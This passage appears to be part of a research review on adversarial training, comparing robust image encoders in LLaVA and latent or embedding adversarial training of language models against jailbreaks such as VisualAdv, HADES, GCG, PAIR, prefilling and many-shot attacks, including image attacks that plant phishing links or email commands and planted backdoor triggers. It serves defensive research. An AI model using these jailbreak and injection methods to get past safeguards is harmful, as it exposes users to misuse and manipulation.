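Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ noise combined with small image rotations and shifts. They also warned that their distribution is much simpler than real data and that results on it do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. In the same model with other perturbation budgets, one classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks.

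### The size of the conflict in trained classifiers

Tramèr and Boneh looked for the conflict in real images by training classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255, an L1 budget of 2000/255, or both. For joint training, they computed both attacks on each image and trained on the more damaging one. In the last column of the table, an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands both types of attack.

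| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Under L∞ attack (%) | Under L1 attack (%) | Under either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Worse of the two | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Most of the robustness from L1 training carried over to L∞ attacks, but L∞ training left the classifier vulnerable to L1 attacks. Joint training worked far better than one might expect from the theorem, though the resulting classifier scored about four or five percentage points lower on each attack than one trained against that attack alone.

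The failure was more striking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A classifier trained against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 kept 91.1% accuracy under those attacks but only 11.3% under L2 attacks, where an undefended classifier scored 8.5%. Its first layer had learned to filter out changes of up to 0.3 to black pixels. L2 attacks could change a few pixels by more than 0.3, which defeated this defence.

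The same threshold also kept projected gradient descent from finding the weakness, because small changes to a black pixel had no effect on the loss and so gave no gradient to follow. This made the classifier's robustness appear to transfer to L2 attacks. The classifier scored 78.1% under a gradient-based L2 attack, higher than a classifier trained on L2 attacks directly, but an attack that used no gradients cut its accuracy to 14.0%.

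An MNIST classifier trained jointly on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks reached only 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on both L∞ noise and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of the two for each picture, and 56.0% when the attacker could split a perturbation budget between them.

### Later training on many perturbation types

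Later work reduced these conflicts without producing general protection. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They divided each accuracy by that of a small network trained on the same attack. The highest average score was 67.76 out of 100, from a classifier trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with extra data. A classifier trained only on L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images added, scored 65.44.

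These averages support some transfer, but worst-case results were very poor. Even the best defence scored only 3.30 on the attack it handled worst, meaning at most 3.3% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%. Extra training data raised the average but barely changed the worst case. Longer training also raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, a decline Dai and colleagues traced to elastic attacks. None of the 16 defences had been trained on all the attacks in the test, so the benchmark mostly measures protection against attacks not used in training.

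In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried instead to raise accuracy against a known list of attacks. They observed that a single round of L1 training removed much of an L∞-robust classifier's L∞ robustness. Their method penalises differences between the classifier's predictions on versions of the same picture altered by L∞ and L1 attacks, using only pictures that it already labels correctly under L∞ attack. Their largest network reached 53.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose among L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, close to its 54.7% under L∞ attack alone. On ImageNet the best result was 29.1%. The CIFAR-10 figure is not comparable with Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1%, because Jiang and Singh used an L∞ budget twice as large.

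Joint training also helped a little against attacks not used in training. In a test with six such attacks, including fog, snow and elastic warping, Jiang and Singh's jointly trained classifier withstood all six on 26.1% of images, compared with 19.1% for an L∞-trained classifier.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, extended the list to 21 attack types. Starting from an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 classifier, they trained briefly on one type at a time and measured how accuracy changed against a selection of the others. Training on norm-limited attacks usually improved robustness to attacks such as snow and blur, but training on most attacks of that second kind reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. Across all the pairs tested, the total loss was larger than the total gain.

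Mixing the types worked much better. Wang and colleagues switched among all 21 during ten passes through the data, favoring types that had recently improved overall robustness. Weighted average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and accuracy on clean pictures rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. Much of the damage from training on one type at a time therefore seems to come from forgetting, which a better schedule can prevent. But the test attacks were the same 21 types used in training, so the gain shows that defenders can cover a longer list of attacks and is little evidence of robustness to attacks they have not listed.

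Small improvements have continued in 2026. *S2O* (2026) adds a new penalty on the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's framework and reports record accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can choose among L∞, L2 and L1. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each picture to a suitable mix of specialised subnetworks. On 100 ImageNet classes, it withstood attacks in all three norms on 39.65% of pictures, compared with 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods. On CIFAR-100, the figure was 18.23%, up from 15.86%. Even when every attack type is known in advance, these classifiers fail on most pictures.

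### Training against the harmful behaviour itself

Advocates of goal-specific training draw a practical conclusion from this record. If protection follows the training attack, a defender who fears harmful text should train against an attacker who is trying to produce harmful text. In the usual formula for adversarial training, the classification loss gives way to the probability of a harmful answer:

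$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ \log P^{\theta}_{x_i+\delta_i}(H)$$

Here H is the set of harmful answers, and each picture xᵢ comes with a harmful request. The defender would add a second loss on ordinary requests, because a chatbot could minimise this loss by refusing everything. In the two-feature example, the new objective acts directly on w₂ and can reduce its sum of 500, which the classification loss did not affect. Targeted latent adversarial training applies the same idea to a language model's internal activations.

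Nobody can list all of H, so defenders train on sample requests and answers, and the argument for specificity applies to those samples too. Suppose the encoder had a third number, w₃·x, which drove a kind of harmful text missing from the samples. Training on the samples would leave w₃ unchanged, just as training on classification left w₂ unchanged. Goal-specific training therefore also depends on transfer, although only from some harmful answers to others. A FARE-style loss needs no samples of harm and would restrain all three numbers, so a defender has reason to combine it with goal-specific training.

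Supporters of generic robustness also reply that the classifier results don't show that two objectives conflict when the attacker must stay within one fixed set of perturbations. In Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, the only objective is classification error, and the conflict comes from giving the attacker two different perturbation sets. Kang and colleagues likewise used one kind of targeted objective for all their attacks.

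They often don't have to conflict. A chatbot could use only the written request to decide whether to refuse, and still use robust features to recognise what is in the picture. In the two-feature example, the defender could cut the sum of w₂ from 500 to 100 without changing w₁. The harmful feature would then move by at most 1.6, below the threshold of 2, and classification would be as robust as before.

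This reply refutes the claim that generic robustness must reduce resistance to misuse. It does not show that robustness transfers automatically, because the original encoder in the example failed on a single perturbation set, where there was no conflict. The classifier experiments are strong evidence about attackers who switch to another kind of change. For attackers who make the same pixel changes but have a different goal, the relevant experiments hold the perturbation set fixed and vary the objective.

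## Do robust image encoders resist images built to elicit harmful text?

Schlarmann and colleagues ran two direct tests in which LLaVA used an image encoder trained on a generic objective and an attacker altered the image's pixels for a harmful purpose. In one, the attacker tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence and kept the pixel changes within the limit used in training. In the other, the attacker accepted any harmful answer, but the limit was at least four times larger.

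### Attacks that demand an exact sentence

The first test simulates a third party who publishes an altered photograph, hoping that someone will show it to a chatbot. The team tried each of six target sentences on 25 photographs. The targets included a phishing link, a false claim about vaccines and a command that would make a chatbot with email access send a message. An attempt succeeded only if LLaVA's output contained the whole target sentence.

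With ordinary CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded at each attack budget, 2/255 and 4/255. With FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255, none succeeded at either budget. Encoders trained at 2/255 also resisted every attempt at 2/255, but at 4/255 the attack succeeded three times against FARE and five times against TeCoA. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 150 would put the true success rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to this attack and to similar targets and photographs.

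*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) raised the budget to 8/255, twice the training budget, and used three targets and 25 photographs. The attack succeeded in 9 of 75 attempts against FARE and in two against Sim-CLIP, an encoder trained to keep the vectors of clean and altered pictures pointing the same way. It never succeeded against the team's own chatbot, which used an encoder of about a billion parameters that other researchers had adversarially trained on web-scale data and then on ImageNet.

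The captions deteriorated before the attacker could control them. At 8/255, the captioning score under attack was 53.9 with FARE, 71.7 with Sim-CLIP and 109.6 with the larger encoder. Malik and colleagues' 2026 paper describes exact-sentence attacks on FARE at 8/255 as largely successful, compared with a 12% success rate in the 2025 paper. Differences in how the language model was fine-tuned may explain part of the gap. The results also differ at the smaller budget of 4/255, where no attacks on FARE succeeded in the 2025 tests but the 2026 paper describes FARE's resistance as only partial.

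### Forty harmful prompts

In the second test, the attacker is the user, who sends the same picture with each harmful request. An attack called VisualAdv optimises that picture to raise the probability of a set of derogatory sentences. Schlarmann and colleagues built a picture for each encoder and perturbation budget and counted LLaVA's harmful answers to 40 prompts. They had trained both robust encoders with a budget of 4/255.

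| Encoder | Unaltered picture | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

Subtracting the clean baseline in the first column from the other columns gives the net number of harmful answers the attack added. With a perturbation of 64/255, it added 24 for ordinary CLIP, 10 for FARE and 9 for TeCoA. At 32/255, it added 16 for CLIP, 3 for FARE and none for TeCoA.

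FARE looks less effective if the baseline is not subtracted. At 32/255, it reduced the total number of harmful answers from 28 to 16 (43%), but it reduced the increase over the baseline from 16 to 3 (81%). The increase better measures the encoder's robustness, while the total matters more to anyone deciding whether the chatbot is safe to release. More than half of FARE's harmful answers at 64/255 correspond to harm LLaVA would produce with an unaltered picture.

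LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, answered about 30% of these requests harmfully without any attack, and a more stable encoder cannot remove that baseline. A chatbot with better safety training would start from a lower baseline, but a perturbation might then have more refusals to overturn. The results therefore can't be applied directly to current models.

The remaining protection varied by type of prompt. Between 32/255 and 64/255, harmful answers to the 11 prompts about attacking people's identity rose from 2 to 10 with TeCoA and from 3 to 9 with FARE. Ordinary CLIP had already reached 11. At 64/255, the 13 prompts about crime produced only 1 or 2 harmful answers with the robust encoders, compared with 9 with ordinary CLIP. VisualAdv's sample sentences are derogatory remarks about groups of people, so the robust encoders may have failed first on the requests closest to what the attacker optimised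 for. If so, an attacker who optimised for answers about crime might do better on those prompts.

These numbers are small, and each entry in the table comes from one optimised picture. Even if we ignore variation between pictures, a result of 23 harmful answers out of 40 has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The gap between ordinary CLIP and the robust encoders is large enough to take seriously, but the gaps between TeCoA and FARE are too small.

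### Why TeCoA did as well as FARE

TeCoA, which trains on classification, allowed no more harmful answers than FARE under any of the three attacks. The two-feature example had suggested that FARE should do better, because training on classification left untouched a feature that drove harmful text, whereas FARE's loss would have penalised movement in that feature.

Another measurement by Schlarmann and colleagues helps explain why. On 500 ImageNet photographs, they measured the squared distance between each encoder's vector and the original CLIP's vector for the unaltered picture. They then searched for perturbations at 4/255 that maximized this distance.

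| Encoder | Clean picture | Attacked picture | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 | 42.3 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 | 34.3 |

TeCoA's vectors are far from the original ones even on clean pictures, but an attack moves them little further away. To see what this implies about their own movement, let o be the difference between an encoder's clean vector and the original CLIP's, and let m be the movement caused by a perturbation. The new squared distance is

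$$\|o+m\|^2=\|o\|^2+2\,o\cdot m+\|m\|^2$$

If the attacker can push the vector about equally far in opposite directions, they can choose the direction that makes the middle term zero or positive, so the squared distance rises by at least ‖m‖². If the search also found the largest distances, the increases in the table are upper limits on the average squared movement. Their square roots are about 6.5 for TeCoA, 5.9 for FARE and 30 for ordinary CLIP. TeCoA's training on classification made the vectors nearly as stable as FARE's training on the vectors themselves.

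The two-feature example left out this benefit from shared layers. The TeCoA loss also compares every picture with 1,000 class names instead of with a single direction.

FARE also depends on shared layers more than its formula suggests. A CLIP encoder produces a vector for each patch of the picture and one summary vector, called the class token. Schlarmann and colleagues applied the FARE loss only to the class token because they saw no benefit from including the other vectors in early experiments. But LLaVA's input comes from the patch vectors in the encoder's second-to-last layer, which neither method trained directly. FARE's stability, like the other method's, had to carry over to those vectors through the shared layers, which makes the similar jailbreak results less surprising.

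TeCoA may also have gained some resistance by conveying less about the picture, since a chatbot that ignored pictures would be immune to altered ones. On a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a photograph, LLaVA's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.5 with ordinary CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. TeCoA therefore lost more ordinary usefulness than FARE for similar jailbreak results.

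### Toxic text at larger budgets

Malik and colleagues ran the same kind of attack at budgets up to 128/255. They paired each attack picture with far more prompts, about 1,200, designed to draw out toxic text. The Detoxify classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 on attributes such as obscenity, insult or threat, and the team counted an answer as toxic if a score exceeded 0.5.

They compared chatbots built on ordinary CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP with two built on AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder adversarially pretrained on image-text pairs from the web. One of the two received standard LLaVA training. The other also received adversarial training in the layers after the encoder, using image perturbations of up to 4/255 designed to spoil its answers to ordinary requests. None of the training targeted jailbreaks.

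| Encoder and training | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, standard training | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, every robust encoder at least halved the number of toxic outputs. At 128/255, however, FARE produced 85 more toxic outputs than ordinary CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L was much more robust, producing about 270 or fewer at every budget, but at 64/255 it produced only 27 fewer than FARE with standard training.

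As expected, the extra adversarial training reduced AdvXLCLIP-L's count at the three budgets, by 21, 20 and 10. These reductions are small compared with the difference between AdvXLCLIP-L and ordinary CLIP, so most of the protection seems to come from the encoder.

Malik and colleagues do not report how many outputs in this test were toxic with unaltered images. Some probably would have been, because the prompts invite toxic text. If AdvXLCLIP-L's baseline were 200 toxic outputs, the attack at 16/255 would have added only 17, but if it were 50, the attack would have added 167. The counts support a ranking of the chatbots under this attack, but they do not show how much harm the perturbations caused.

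### A check on the attack

A larger budget can only help an attacker who searches well. Every picture allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255 and at 128/255, provided the attack starts from the same picture. Let N(z) be the number of toxic outputs that picture z produces, and let V(ε) be the largest number achievable at budget ε:

$$V(\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} N(x+\delta),\qquad V(16/255)\le V(64/255)\le V(128/255)$$

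With ordinary CLIP, the number of toxic outputs fell from 573 at a budget of 16/255 to 503 at 64/255, then rose to 541. The attacker could have reused the first image at the larger budgets and obtained about 573 toxic outputs. Either the search missed better images, or its objective didn't closely track the number of toxic outputs. Both are possible, because VisualAdv raises the probability of its sample sentences and doesn't directly maximise that number.

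The measured counts are therefore lower bounds on vulnerability, apart from random variation in the outputs. Using the best picture found at any budget up to 128/255 raises ordinary CLIP's count at 128/255 to 573 and cuts FARE's excess over CLIP from 85 to 53. A better search might remove that excess, and might also find more damaging pictures for the robust encoders, including at 16/255, where their protection looks strongest.

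The reversal is even less certain because the team's two papers conflict. *Robust-LLaVA*, by Malik and colleagues, reports the same counts for ordinary CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP as the 2026 paper, but labels them 128/255 instead of 64/255. If the labels in *Robust-LLaVA* are right, FARE produced 299 toxic outputs at 128/255 and ordinary CLIP produced 503, so there was no reversal at that budget. The two papers also attach an identical row, with 272 toxic outputs, to different encoders. At least one of the papers almost certainly contains a labelling error.

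The budgets in the 2026 paper fit the monotonicity check better. If the counts for 64/255 and 128/255 were swapped, FARE's total would fall from 626 to 299 as the budget doubled, a much larger violation than the one for ordinary CLIP. Still, the reversal needs to be repeated with several attack images at each budget before anyone treats it as a property of FARE.

### Budgets beyond the training range

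FARE and TeCoA were trained at 4/255, so the jailbreak tests used between 4 and 32 times their training budget. The theoretical bound on harmful output gives no guarantee at any of these sizes. Neither Schlarmann and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues report a jailbreak test at 4/255, which would keep the budget fixed while testing whether robustness transfers.

Stable features alone therefore can't easily explain the protection at 16/255 and 32/255. Even at 4/255, an untargeted attack cut LLaVA's captioning score with FARE from 102.4 to 40.9. In the 2026 tests at 8/255, Malik and colleagues' strongest attack cut FARE's average captioning score from 87.6 to 13.0. An attacker at 32/255 can do at least that much damage to what the language model receives, yet VisualAdv added only three harmful answers with FARE at that budget.

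One explanation is that spoiling a caption is easier than steering a chatbot into harmful text, because almost any large change in the features will spoil a caption. The other is that the jailbreak attack was weak. It used the same picture for every request and optimised it on sample sentences, whereas the captioning attacks optimised a separate perturbation for each photograph. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, but Schlarmann and colleagues' warning that they might have overestimated robustness fits the second.

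A user who can upload any picture doesn't have to keep changes to an image within any limit, even one as large as 128/255. Robust encoders succeed most clearly in the exact-sentence test, against a third party who needs the photograph to look innocent.

### Sim-CLIP+ and pictures that contain harmful content

In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) reasoned that the kind of training that made Sim-CLIP resist gradient-based perturbations should also protect against optimised jailbreak images, because those are found by following gradients too. They developed the encoder into Sim-CLIP+ and reported substantially better robustness to jailbreaks, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

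The shared search method is a reason to expect some transfer, even though the attackers' objectives differ. The original Sim-CLIP allowed fewer toxic outputs than FARE at 16/255 (238 against 274) but many more at 64/255 (422 against 299), which shows how incomplete the protection can be. Hossain and Imteaj describe their training as obscuring the gradients that attackers use. This could make a gradient-based attack fail without removing the weakness, as happened with the MNIST classifier whose first layer filtered out small changes.

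Some image jailbreaks do not rely on small perturbations. In the black-box version of an attack called HADES, the picture displays harmful words as readable text, along with a generated image chosen to make the chatbot more likely to comply with a harmful instruction. The attacker has no limit on how much the pixels can change. A perfectly stable encoder would pass the words on to the language model accurately, so there is no obvious reason to expect robustness to perturbations to protect against this attack.

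Malik and colleagues nevertheless found some resistance in their 2025 tests on 600 harmful instructions. The table shows the attack success rate against each chatbot, as judged by the language model Beaver-7B, and the chatbot's accuracy on TextVQA, a test that involves reading text in ordinary photographs. ViT-G and ViT-H are the two large adversarially trained encoders in *Robust-LLaVA*.

| Encoder | HADES success rate (%) | TextVQA accuracy on clean pictures (%) |
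|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| FARE | 55.9 | 33.4 |
| Sim-CLIP | 55.8 | 24.9 |
| ViT-G | 48.1 | 24.3 |
| ViT-H | 45.4 | 25.1 |

The robust encoders reduced the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points, but they also made LLaVA worse at reading text in pictures. Some of the reduction may have come from LLaVA failing to read the harmful words. Reading ability doesn't fully predict the success rate, since Sim-CLIP reads about as badly as ViT-G and ViT-H but allowed more successful attacks. Separating robustness from poor reading would require comparing robust and ordinary encoders that read equally well.

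ViT-G and ViT-H also show that encoders with similar generic robustness can differ in their resistance to misuse. Under attack at 4/255, ViT-G averaged 43.3 across two captioning tests and TextVQA, and ViT-H averaged 41.4. In the 2025 VisualAdv test, ViT-G produced 137 toxic outputs and ViT-H produced 272, but ViT-H did slightly better under HADES. The VisualAdv comparison is tentative because the label on the row with 272 toxic outputs is uncertain.

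### Adversarial training behind a fragile encoder

A defender might train the rest of the chatbot to withstand any attacks that an encoder trained for generic robustness doesn't stop. Malik and colleagues tried this with a frozen CLIP encoder, and the chatbot performed worse both on clean pictures and under attack.

The training and test threat models matched closely, since both used perturbations that spoiled correct captions and answers. The adversarially trained chatbot still failed, even at the training budget of 4/255. Under a single-label attack at that budget, its average captioning score was 3.3, compared with 9.6 without adversarial training. Adversarial training also lowered average question-answering accuracy on clean pictures from 54.5% to 36.5%.

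The later layers cannot repair this weakness. Suppose permitted perturbations can make a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a bus produce the same feature vectors. The language model then receives identical input for both, so it cannot caption both correctly, and more training cannot recover the information the encoder has lost. Ordinary CLIP may not allow exact collisions, but it comes close enough to be dangerous, since attackers at 2/255 could make every photograph in the exact-sentence test produce the same chosen sentence.

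Training on such inputs can also damage clean performance. If the features no longer reliably identify the picture, the model can most safely reduce its training loss by giving vague answers that fit many pictures. This would explain the drop in clean scores and is consistent with Malik and colleagues' suggestion that fragile features destabilise the connection between vision and language. Starting the adversarial training earlier, when LLaVA first learns to connect the encoder to the language model, helped only slightly, with average captioning scores of 60.8 on clean pictures and 4.9 at 4/255.

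The same procedure worked when the frozen encoder was AdvXLCLIP-L. The captioning score was 92.1 on clean images and 81.2 at 4/255. The gain over standard training appeared mainly under the strongest attack at 8/255, where the captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. Both experiments used three-step attacks during training, so a weak training attack alone cannot explain why the experiment with ordinary CLIP failed.

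When the training also changed AdvXLCLIP-L, the captioning score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, probably because the short additional training weakened robustness that the encoder had acquired from much more data. However, an encoder doesn't have to be robust before adversarial training begins. FARE and TeCoA both started from ordinary CLIP and became robust within two passes through ImageNet, because their training changed the encoder itself.

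The failure with ordinary CLIP also does not rule out protecting against misuse in the later layers. An attack on a fragile encoder can destroy the image information needed for a correct caption, but a language model could still learn to refuse based on the written request alone. Malik and colleagues trained against attacks that spoil answers to ordinary requests, which did not specifically encourage the model to learn this.

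## In language models, does it matter what the training attacker wanted?

Malik and colleagues trained against an attacker that never tried to obtain harmful text. Experiments on text-only language models test more directly whether that choice matters, because researchers have kept the kind of perturbation the same and changed the training attacker's goal.

Most of these experiments use latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes a model's internal activations instead of its input. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, but activations are vectors of continuous numbers, so a defender can limit the size of a change to them and search for the worst one by following gradients.

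### How latent adversarial training works

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbed the residual stream at four layers spread through the network (8, 16, 24 and 30).

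Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer y\*. With the weights fixed, projected gradient descent searches for a perturbation δ to add to the model's activations f(x) at the positions of the request's tokens. The perturbation is limited separately at each of the four layers, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The defender then keeps δ in place and updates the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A second loss, calculated on ordinary requests without perturbation, penalises drift from the model's original predictions.

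An untargeted attacker tries to make the desired answer unlikely:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ -\log P_\theta\big(y\mid f(x)+\delta\big)$$

A targeted attacker tries to make a chosen harmful answer likely:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log P_\theta\big(y^{*}\mid f(x)+\delta\big)$$

Sheshadri's targeted attacker also had a term for pushing the model away from the refusal, so its goal included most of the untargeted one.

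Users of a chatbot cannot edit its activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) train against such edits as a substitute for inputs that developers have not thought of. Some activations correspond to no possible prompt, so the training attacker has more freedom than a user. They hope that a failure that is hard to trigger with text will be easier to trigger from inside the model.

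### Why the goal could matter

As with classifiers, training against the untargeted attacker should in theory work better, because a model that keeps refusing cannot give a harmful answer. This holds only if the defender finds the worst perturbation every time and trains until that perturbation no longer works.

A short training run may not get that far. Suppose one perturbation leaves a 1% probability of refusal and makes the model write nonsense the rest of the time. Another leaves a 5% probability of refusal but produces a harmful answer 90% of the time. The untargeted loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, for the first perturbation and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, for the second. The untargeted attacker chooses the first because its loss is higher, and the defender uses that update to train the model to resist it. A targeted attacker would have chosen the second.

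The untargeted loss also rises when the model still refuses but words its refusal differently from y, so part of the training attack can go toward changes that no misuse attacker would want.

### The comparison on Llama-3-8B

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two goals on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They generated the harmful requests with one language model, the harmful answers with a second and the refusals with a third. After training, they ran six misuse attacks:

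- A direct request leaves the wording unchanged.
- A prefilling attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer.
- PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the target's replies.
- AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to choose extra tokens that make a compliant answer more likely.
- The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and the team combined it with GCG.

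The grader was StrongReject, which is based on GPT-4o. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With untargeted attacker | With targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
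| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the untargeted version as comparable or slightly worse on most attacks and much worse on prefilling and GCG. The close results on direct requests, AutoPrompt and many-shot attacks are less informative because refusal training alone had already cut success rates to 3.3% or less, leaving little room for the attacker's goal to make a difference. On PAIR, the gap was 6.6 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.7 points on GCG, although the ratio between the success rates was smaller.

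More surprisingly, adding an untargeted attacker to refusal training made the model more vulnerable to prefilling, raising that attack's success rate from 13.5% to 37.5%. The standard errors on both figures are below two points. The success rate of GCG also rose, from 3.9% to 7.6%, but that difference is uncertain with only three runs.

The weight update suggests a reason. It lowers the probability of the harmful answer y\* token by token, which trains the model not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. A targeted attacker makes those continuations likely, so the update has something to correct. If an untargeted attacker produces nonsense, the harmful continuations are already unlikely and the update has little effect on them. A prefilling attack then puts the model in a situation it has not been trained to handle. GCG searches for tokens that raise the probability of a chosen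 compliant answer, which is close to what the targeted training attacker did.

Targeted training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.8% to 61.3%, whereas the untargeted version scored 63.6%. Both versions answered nearly all the harmless requests in a separate test, so blanket refusal does not explain the targeted version's advantage.

The success rates are uncertain because they depend on the judge. After reading answers by hand, the team estimated that in some cases most of the attacks StrongReject labelled successful had failed. The HarmBench benchmark's judge labelled attacks successful much more often. It gave PAIR a success rate of 54.0% against the original model, compared with StrongReject's 8.9%, and 9.3% against the targeted version. The untargeted version was not included in the HarmBench results, so the estimate of how much worse it does comes only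 from StrongReject.

Two details of the training could also have affected the gap. Both versions included another attacker that perturbed the vectors representing tokens before the first layer, and it is unclear from the description whether the untargeted version also removed that attacker's harmful target. The team chose perturbation limits by trying several values, and the best limit for one goal may not be the best for the other.

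Even the untargeted attacker in this experiment was far from generic. It worked on harmful requests and was designed to prevent refusals, and the weight update still used examples of harmful answers. A defender who trained on captions or general questions would have none of this information, so the gap between generic and targeted training is probably larger than the gap in the table.

### Training without a harmful target

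Casper and colleagues' earlier experiments came closer to generic training. Their attacker only raised the loss on the desired output. They compared this attack with random perturbations of the same size in the same layer and with adversarial perturbations of the input, which for text models meant the token vectors.

They trained a classifier on ImageNet and tested it with 18 attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. They plotted accuracy on clean pictures against accuracy under attack and measured the area under the best trade-offs. Latent training increased this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the models they saved during ordinary adversarial training were less robust to the 18 attacks than the model was at the start.

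The benefit was much smaller for text. A classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured improved on handwritten adversarial examples by about 1% more with latent training than with perturbed token vectors.

The test most relevant to misuse used Llama-2-7B-chat. Casper's team first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then on desirable examples alone while an attacker perturbed layer 4. They wanted the model to forget the undesirable text, so they measured how strongly it still predicted such text. On BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled harmless or harmful, perturbing layer 4 gave a better trade-off than perturbing the token vectors. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the choice of method made almost no difference, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers were so similar.

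They also planted eight triggers, keywords that made the model output a fixed string of nonsense. Latent training removed the triggers better on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails. In some configurations, all three methods, including random perturbations, strengthened the triggers. Training against an attacker that targets no particular failure can therefore leave a specific failure in place or make it worse, as the prefilling results on Llama-3 also suggest.

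The BeaverTails result is modest evidence that training without a harmful target can make harmful text less likely. But Casper and colleagues didn't test the language model with jailbreaks, and a model that rarely predicts harmful text by default may still produce it for someone who searches for a prompt that elicits it. They also used harm to choose the training data, since the desirable examples were ones people had labelled harmless. They suggested a targeted attacker as future work, and two of them, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, later tested one with Sheshadri.

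### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the attack to the token embeddings, the vectors that a language model's first layer takes as input. Their attacker had a harmful target from the beginning. For each harmful request, it used ten gradient steps to change every token's embedding so that a particular harmful answer became more likely. The changes had to stay within an L2 limit set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings.

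They trained models with two methods, CAT and CAPO. CAT raises the probability of a fixed refusal, lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and adds ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. CAPO compares how strongly the trained model and the original model prefer the refusal to the harmful answer, and needs no ordinary conversations. The table shows results on 40 harmful requests and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

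| Model and training | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70.0 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5.0 | 15.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25.0 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 |

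Protection against small changes to embeddings carried over to GCG, which adds whole tokens to the prompt. Against PAIR it was unreliable. Phi-3 trained with CAT refused about a third of the harmless requests and was still as vulnerable to PAIR as before. The training and test attackers both wanted harmful answers, so a matching goal was not enough. (The next section takes up attackers who make a different kind of change.)

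A control experiment shows that the protection came from the training attacker and not just from extra training to refuse. Training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40, compared with 52.5 points when the attacker was present. For Phi-3, the same control raised the success rate by 2.5 points.

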